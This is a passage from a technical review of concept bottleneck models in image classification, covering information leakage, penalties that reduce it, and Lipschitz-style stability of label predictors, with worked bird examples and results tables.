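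Write X for the image, Cⱼ for the true value of concept j, and Zⱼ for its score. The encoder computes the score from the image alone, so the information in the score splits into two parts:

I(Zⱼ; X) = I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ) + I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ).

The first part is information about the concept. The second, I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), is the information the score still gives about the image once we know whether the concept is present. The minimal CBM of Almudévar and colleagues penalizes only the second part.

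They can't compute it directly, so they penalize an upper limit. For each concept, they set a target that depends only on the true annotation, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. During training they add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the encoder's output. Under these assumptions,

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) ≤ average of ½ × (encoder output − target)².

The training objective becomes

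label error + β × concept error + γ × squared distance from the targets,

where γ sets how strict the bottleneck is. If every striped bird has an output of exactly 3 for "striped chest", the score cannot distinguish one striped species from another.

The noise matters as much as the targets. Suppose Savannah sparrows average 3.13 and song sparrows 2.87, the same gap in logits as between the earlier scores of 0.83 and 0.79. A label predictor with large weights could separate the two species perfectly if there were no noise. With it, the best possible guess from this score is right only 55% of the time, and the formula limits the leaked information to about 0.012 bits. But sixty-four such scores with independent noise would together allow a correct guess 85% of the time.

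To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known features from the concept set. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about these features the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. In the Shapes3D images, the label was an object's shape, which followed from the concepts together with the withheld floor and wall colors.

| Model | Shapes3D: leaked | Shapes3D: labels correct | CIFAR-10: leaked | CIFAR-10: labels correct | Birds: leaked | Birds: labels correct |
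|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 18.1% | 100% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 18.4% | 29.7% | 18.2% | 68.9% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 2.5% | 100% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 0.2% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 70.8% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On Shapes3D, the strict version removed the withheld information completely, and task accuracy fell to about 30%. A faithful bottleneck should produce this drop, because 30% is roughly what the concepts alone support. Concept predictions remained nearly as accurate as before, and on birds their accuracy fell from 96.3% to 95.8%.

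The third row gives a reason not to rely on the leakage figure alone. With low γ, the scores contained very little information about the floor and wall colors, yet the model still got every label right. The scores must therefore have contained the object's shape. Knowing the shape reveals little about the colors, so the shape information barely affected the measure.

The autoregressive model's accuracy of 29.7% suggests that it leaks less than the ordinary one, although it seems to leak as much in Almudévar and colleagues' measurements. They measured the continuous values inside its encoder, but its label predictor receives only yes or no. Extra information that never reaches the label predictor can't make the explanation of the label unfaithful, though it does make the encoder's values harder to interpret.

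The penalty was much less effective on photographs. Leakage on CIFAR-10 barely changed, and the reduction on birds was about as large as the variation between training runs. This may be partly because I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) also counts legitimate uncertainty, such as a lower score for a thick bill that is out of focus. The penalty can reach zero only if the encoder is never uncertain, and its concept predictions on CIFAR-10 were only about 85% accurate.

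Minimal CBMs also make interventions more natural. A user who answers "yes" sets the concept score to its target, 3, whereas Koh and colleagues had to pick a percentile. On CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, minimal CBMs with low or medium γ benefited most when users corrected only some of the concepts. Correcting many concepts in ordinary CBMs could increase the error.

Galliamov and colleagues penalize the total, I(Zⱼ; X), instead of the second part alone. This also discourages a score from carrying information about its own concept, so other terms in the objective have to preserve that information. In practice the penalty did little harm to accuracy. On birds, a soft joint model's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% and its concept accuracy from 95.6% to 96.1%. On AwA2 the changes were small and mixed. They also report less leakage, but penalizing the total is a less direct way to reduce leakage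 than penalizing the second part alone.

### Penalizing extra information about the label

A still looser approach targets only information that helps predict the label. Moreau and colleagues turned Parisini and colleagues' leakage score into a penalty for CBMs that take images and text together. For concept i, with score ĉᵢ, true value cᵢ and label y, the penalty is

[(I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)]².

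Squaring a leakage of 0.15, as in the earlier "red wing" example, gives a penalty of 0.0225. Squaring also penalizes a score that reveals too little. The researchers replace each score with a narrow bell curve so that the estimate changes smoothly with the score, which makes it usable in training. They phase in the penalty so that it doesn't disturb the early learning of concepts.

They also replace the weighted sum in the label predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold layer, which passes each concept score through a learned curve and adds up the results, so a user can still plot how each concept affects each class. The new layer addresses another cause of leakage, a label predictor that is too simple.

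Their main example is a dataset of news articles with pictures, which the model sorts into sports, music, food and technology. Early in training, the scores for "athletic performance" differed between articles about food, music and technology, although the concept is not obviously relevant to any of them. By the end of training, the three score distributions had almost merged. On this dataset, adding the penalty cut leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%.

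On 15 bird species, the complete method was much more accurate than independent training, but it did not always leak less. With a small image-and-text network, the complete method identified 79.3% of the birds, compared with 66.2% for independent training, and leaked slightly less (0.026 against 0.032). With a larger network, the complete method identified 85.3%, compared with 72.3%, but it leaked more (0.045 against 0.025) and its concept error was over three times as large. The bird task is also unusual because the researchers generated the text descriptions from the annotated attributes, so the input contained many of the concepts in words.

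Moreau and colleagues tested interventions by replacing the news model's predicted concepts with reference values, one after another. Only their model kept improving in accuracy. The independent model improved at first and then declined slightly, and a model trained with a temporary residual path got worse. This is good evidence that the label predictor works with the intended concept values. But the model started at about 98% accuracy, which left little room for improvement, and the reference values came from automatic similarity scores, so the test doesn't show that people would agree with those values.

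The penalty can miss two problems. It compares only amounts of information, so a "striped chest" score could lose some information about stripes, gain the same amount about a yellow eyebrow, and incur no penalty. It also applies to one concept at a time. In the earlier sparrow model that used the difference between "striped chest" and "striped sides", each score alone could reveal little about the species even though the two together determined it. The targets in a minimal CBM handle this case better, because they pull both scores towards the same fixed value.

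### What remains without leakage

None of these methods can supply information that the concept set lacks. Accuracy on MPI3D, another set of object images, fell from 99.9% to 24.9% when Almudévar and colleagues applied their strictest penalty. The explanation became more faithful because the model stopped using what the explanation left out, but few people would want a model that inaccurate. Anyone whose concept set is incomplete has to add concepts or accept a partial explanation.

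As the raven with the blurred bill showed, the same list can also get different labels without any leakage, unless the model rounds. Suppose that a minimal CBM has learned

t = (5/3) × (a + b) − 2,

which is the raven formula rewritten for scores from −3 to 3. Two photographs show a thick bill clearly, but branches hide part of the tail, and the scores are (3, −1.9) and (3, −1.7). The list is the same both times, but the first photograph gets "crow" and the second "raven".

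The model is unsure in both cases, giving "raven" a probability of 46% in one and 54% in the other. If the weights and the constant were ten times as large, the probabilities would be 16% and 84%, and the penalties on leakage do not limit the size of the weights or the constant. Nobody appears to have run Opsahl and Antun's attack on a minimal CBM or on one trained with the leakage penalty, so it isn't known how often such pairs lie close to real photographs.

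## Whether forcing similar concepts to give similar outputs restores faithfulness

Even without leakage, a label predictor can react sharply to small differences between scores. The direct remedy is to limit that reaction. If f(c) is the probability that the label predictor gives a class for the concept scores c, the aim is

|f(c) − f(c′)| ≤ L × ‖c − c′‖

for any two sets of scores c and c′, where ‖c − c′‖ is the straight-line distance between them. The smallest L that makes this true is the label predictor's Lipschitz constant. With L = 1, moving the scores by 0.01 cannot change the probability by more than one percentage point.

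A bottleneck does not make outputs smooth by itself, so anyone who wants smoothness has to train for it. In the bird experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the CBM changed its label slightly more often than the ordinary network at every strength of alteration, although only the difference for five flipped concepts remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Steepness and distance to the boundary

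In the raven example, the label predictor computes t = 10a + 10b − 12. The weights (10, 10) have a length of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, so t changes by at most 14.1 per unit of distance. The logistic function's maximum slope is 1/4, so L is 14.1/4, or about 3.5.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) gives the exact constant for a label predictor with many classes whose scores are weighted sums. The constant is the largest distance between the weights of any two classes, divided by 2√2. For ravens and crows it is 5.0 instead of 3.5, because the constant includes the change in both probabilities.

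How close an image is to a change of label is a separate matter. Write w for the weights and δ for a step that brings t to 0, so that w·δ = −t. A step of a given length changes t most when it points along w, and it then changes t by ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖. The shortest step that reaches the boundary therefore has length

|t| / ‖w‖.

The first raven image had scores of (0.90, 0.35) and t = 0.5, so it is 0.5/14.1 = 0.035 from the boundary. The shortest route to the boundary lowers both scores by 0.025, whereas an attacker who changes only the bill score has to lower it by 0.05. With more classes, one repeats the calculation for each rival class, using the differences in t and in the weights, and takes the smallest distance.

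Multiplying the weights and the constant by ten leaves this distance at 0.035 but raises L from 3.5 to 35. A model's images can therefore lie far from the boundary while its output still changes abruptly there. Both numbers also depend on the scale of the scores. If the scores are logits, training can double every logit and halve every weight, which halves L and doubles the distances without changing any output. So a limit on L means little unless the scores have a fixed range.

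Neither number covers the encoder, which may turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the scores. If the encoder has its own Lipschitz constant, K, an attacker must change the image by at least the distance in concept space divided by K. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of network layers designed to limit such constants. Networks built from these layers can guarantee a prediction after one run, whereas the randomized smoothing of Zhang and colleagues needed 1,000 votes.

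### Stable weights on unstable concepts

The idea of enforcing stability is older than the present form of the CBM. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed a network that computes

t = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

The explanation for an image x consists of its concept values, h₁(x) to hₖ(x), and their weights, θ₁(x) to θₖ(x). In the main design, the network finds its own concepts by learning to reconstruct images from a few values, and a person interprets each concept by looking at the training images that activate it most.

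The weights also depend on the image, so a sum of this form explains nothing by itself. The network could give "striped chest" a weight of 4 in one photograph and −4 in a nearly identical one. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require that, for images x close to any image x₀,

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L × ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.

Two neighboring images with exactly the same concept values therefore have the same weights, and hence the same output. Without this condition, the weights would be a residual path, since they are computed from the whole image. The condition applies only to neighbors, however. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered imposing it on all pairs of images but thought this might be too restrictive.

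When the image changes, t changes partly because the concepts change and partly because the weights do. The training penalty is the size of the second part,

‖∇t(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖,

where ∇t(x) is the rate at which t changes with each pixel and J(x) holds the same rates for the concepts. If the penalty is zero, the network behaves around x like a weighted sum with fixed weights.

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on handwritten digits, from 99.1% without it to 98.7% at its strongest. On data about criminal reoffending and breast cancer, there was a trade-off between stability and accuracy, although the penalty often improved accuracy too. The weights were much more stable than the explanations from post-hoc methods such as SHAP.

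A year later, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the concept values, which the condition leaves unconstrained. They altered a handwritten 9 so that its concept values approached those of a 2, but the network still labeled it "9" and the weights on the concepts hardly changed. Across the test set, the attack typically brought a digit's concept values closer to those of a digit with a different label than an unaltered digit's values were to those of its nearest match with the same label. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, a loose limit, but the altered 9 was still recognizable.

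The stability measure could not have revealed this problem. It divides the change in the weights by the change in the concepts, so an attack that moves the concepts a long way makes the explanation look more stable. Zheng and colleagues also attacked a prototype-based network whose weights are constant, so its measured instability is always zero. They still managed to alter an image of a 2 so that it most resembled the network's prototype of a 0, while the network continued to classify it as a 2.

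Their altered 9 is also a case of similar concepts with different labels, because it has nearly the same concept values as a real 2. The difference in labels must come from the weights, which the network computes separately for each image. The condition permits this because a 9 and a 2 are not neighbors.

Zheng and colleagues suggested fixing this by either training on attacked images or imposing a Lipschitz condition on the concepts as well. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* tried the first fix on CBMs, with partial success. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) still trains with the original penalty and again measures only the stability of the weights.

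### The Faithful Vision-Language Concept model

Label-free CBMs introduced a new source of instability, because a language model writes their concepts and CLIP scores them. *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which slight changes to a photograph of an operating room and to the wording of the concepts changed both the leading concepts and the label.

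Their Faithful Vision-Language Concept model replaces the concept layer of a label-free CBM with one that should have four properties:

- Its highest-scoring concepts largely match those of the original model.
- Its highest-scoring concepts stay largely the same when small noise disturbs the scores.
- Its predictions stay close to those of the original model.
- Its predictions change little when small noise disturbs the scores.

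Training keeps the image network fixed and minimizes a weighted sum of four terms, one for each property. The two terms about noise use the worst disturbance that an algorithm can find within a fixed size limit. The terms that compare predictions use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Those that compare concepts use a smooth substitute for the number of shared top concepts, because a count provides no gradient for training.

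The last property is close to the inequality at the start of this section. But as Lai and colleagues write the objective, training adjusts only the concept layer. The label predictor is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so the same noise shifts its class scores by the same amount before and after training. Training can only move the concept scores to where this shift matters less, such as further from a boundary.

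The table shows how much the concept scores and outputs changed on CUB, as a percentage of their original length.

| Disturbance | Concepts, label-free CBM | Concepts, new model | Outputs, label-free CBM | Outputs, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for 10% of concept words | 23.2% | 1.2% | 34.1% | 0.2% |
| Noise in the image | 17.1% | 1.0% | 22.3% | 0.2% |
| Both, plus noise in the text embeddings | 19.5% | 2.2% | 35.4% | 4.5% |

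The changes fell by about 90% on average across all four datasets. Accuracy on birds under the combined disturbance was 74.4%, compared with 73.7% for the label-free CBM.

The 17% shift in concept scores in the second row is hard to explain for a fixed model, because the image noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, well below one brightness level of an ordinary image. Perhaps the figure also includes differences between training runs. The shift did not lower the label-free CBM's accuracy, which was 74.2% without the noise and 74.4% with it.

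Lai and colleagues call a concept faithful when it is stable in these ways. This is a weaker definition than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because a meaningless concept can also be stable. For example, Park's label-free CBM was no less accurate after training on shuffled concept annotations, and making its concept scores more stable would not have made those concepts meaningful.

Much of the same group extended the work to medical images. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (Hu, Lai et al., 2025) adds random noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model, and computes the concepts from the cleaned version. This made the concepts steadier under attack. On blood cell images, the concept vector changed by 51% of its original length, compared with 69% in a label-free CBM.

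But their final layer receives the image features as well as the concept scores. The concept scores are weighted sums of those same features, so they add no information, and the final layer could produce every label without them. One comparison suggests that the labels do rely on the features. Without the noise and cleaning, this design's concepts changed more under attack than the label-free CBM's (81% against 69%), yet its accuracy fell less (8.5 points against 19.3). If the labels depended mainly on the concepts, its accuracy would probably have fallen more.

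*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that even under the strongest corruption of small photographs, its model's lists of concepts kept an overlap above 0.7 with the original lists, about 0.35 higher than a label-free CBM's.

### SPECTRA and the distance of 4,200

SPECTRA, the defensive training method in Sridhar's 2026 paper, works on the label predictor's boundary directly. It adds

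−log(1 + d²)

to the training objective, where d is the distance in concept space from an image's scores to the nearest change of label. Sridhar reports that the typical distance rose from 0.46 to over 4,200, while accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of the original. The table shows how the results depend on the weight of the new term.

| Weight of the new term | Accuracy, 15 species | Reported distance |
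|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.075 | 73.3% | 0.84 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

The headline combines results from two models. The model with a distance of 4,249.58 lost 10.6 points of accuracy. Sridhar recommends the model with the small loss, which had a distance of 14.30.

The larger distances cannot be correct as reported, because two sets of 312 scores between 0 and 1 are at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If a correctly labeled image were further than that from every boundary, all possible scores would lie on the same side as that image, and the model would give every photograph the same label. It would then label about one bird in 15 correctly, but it labels 61.6% correctly.

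A few images with extremely large distances cannot account for the average either. The reported distances match the reciprocal of the average "attackability", where an image's attackability is 1 divided by its distance to a boundary. Small distances dominate this kind of average, so more than 99% of the images would have to be over 17.7 from a boundary for it to reach 4,249.58.

Sridhar computes the distance with the formula for a linear boundary, which divides the margin by the length of the difference in weights. The formula can put the endpoint outside the range of scores that the encoder can produce. For example, in a raven model with t = 0.01a + 0.01b + 0.5, t is 0.51 for the first raven image and the weights have a length of 0.014. The formula therefore gives a distance of 36, although no two points in the square of possible scores are more than 1.4 apart. The calculation is correct,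 but no image can reach the boundary, so the model outputs "raven" for every bird.

SPECTRA's extra term rewards this, because it keeps falling as the distance grows. Training can lower the term by making the classes' weights more alike and relying on the constants to determine the class, which makes the concepts matter less. That can't be the whole explanation, since a model that ignored its concepts would not reach 61.6%. The table lists the distance as "relative" but doesn't define what it is relative to, and the code may have used unbounded values instead of scores. Either could resolve the contradiction, but then the figure would not be a distance between concept scores.

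A realistic distance is much smaller. Two species that differ on 30 of the 312 attributes have true lists 5.5 apart, so a boundary halfway between them is 2.7 from each. Two correctly labeled images of different species cannot both be more than 8.8 from the boundary, so even 14.30 is implausible as a typical value. The rise from 0.46 to 0.84 is believable, and accuracy also improved slightly. That rise would make attacks through the scores harder, but Sridhar did not test whether images with the same rounded list got the same label more often.

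### Why a smooth model can still be unfaithful

A constant label predictor is as smooth as possible, with L = 0, and gives all images with the same list the same label, but its concepts explain nothing. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) describes the reverse problem, in which a method is perfectly stable because it gives every input the same explanation, however wrong. Ordinary training for accuracy discourages both problems, but a good stability score can't show that the training has prevented them.

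Leaked information can also vary smoothly. The earlier sparrow model separated two striped species by a gap of 0.04 in the score for "striped chest", with a weight of 200. Suppose that a limit on L reduces the largest permitted weight to 20. Joint training can respond by widening the gap, so that Savannah sparrows score 0.95 and song sparrows 0.55. The label predictor then computes

t = 20 × (striped chest − 0.75),

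which again gives "Savannah" a probability of 98% for one species and 2% for the other. The list still has "striped chest: yes" for both, and a yellow mark above the eye still decides the label. With Koh and colleagues' weight of 0.01 on the concept error, lowering the song sparrow's score from 0.83 to 0.55 adds only 0.004 to the training objective. Smoothness makes leakage more expensive, but not expensive enough to prevent it here.

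A strict limit on L might even encourage leakage. Moreau and colleagues note that a label predictor too limited for its task is a known cause of leakage, and a strict limit on L restricts the predictor in a similar way. Anyone who imposes such a limit should measure leakage before and after.

Sinha and Zhang treat leakage and sensitivity to small changes as separate faults. Of the ten designs they compare, four address leakage and two address sensitivity, and only one addresses both. These ratings are rough. Sinha and Zhang rate concept embedding models as robust, but Saralajew and colleagues could change such a model's label by blurring a single body part.

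The limit does not constrain a residual path. Photographs G and H got different labels although the distance between their concept scores was zero. At that distance, the inequality allows no difference in output, whatever the value of L. The same can happen in the hybrid models of Opsahl and Antun and in the medical model of Hu and colleagues. Applying the inequality to the whole model, and not just the label predictor, would prevent the residual path from having any influence of its own.

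### What a reader gains

A known, small L rules out large jumps in probability between images with almost identical scores, which are the most troubling case. The label still changes at a boundary, but the probabilities on either side are close.

The constant also determines how precisely a program needs to display the scores. Rounding 112 scores to two decimals moves them by at most 0.005 × √112, or 0.053, in total. If L is 1, a reader with the label predictor's formula can calculate the probability to within 5.3 percentage points. With one decimal, the possible error grows to 53 points. A program could also show the distance to the boundary next to the label, so the user would see that the first raven image is only 0.035 from "crow".

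Smoothness also makes importance-based explanations more stable. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) prove in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that if a model with d inputs has Lipschitz constant L, its SHAP explanations change by at most 2√d × L per unit of change in the input. The raven label predictor takes two scores as input and has L = 3.5, so a change of 0.01 in the scores can change the explanation by at most 0.1.

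An explanation can tell readers more about a model if they also know that the explanation is stable. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out possible models that the prediction alone does not. A gradient, which gives the model's slope at one point, may fail this test because the slope could change right next to that point. It passes if the reader also knows that the slope stays nearly the same nearby. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves a similar result for counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would alter the output.

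The rounded list gains much less. Two images with the same list of n concepts can differ by up to 0.5 on every score, so they can be 0.5 × √n apart, which is half the largest distance between any two images. If a designer makes L small enough to guarantee that images with the same list differ by at most 10 percentage points in probability, then no two images can differ by more than 20 points, so the model could hardly distinguish ravens from crows.

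A limit on L can therefore make the list reliable only if the encoder rarely produces mid-range scores. Minimal CBMs encourage this by pulling each score towards one of two fixed targets. If the raven model's scores all stayed within 0.05 of 0 or 1, two images with the same list would be at most 0.07 apart, and their probabilities could differ by at most 25 points.
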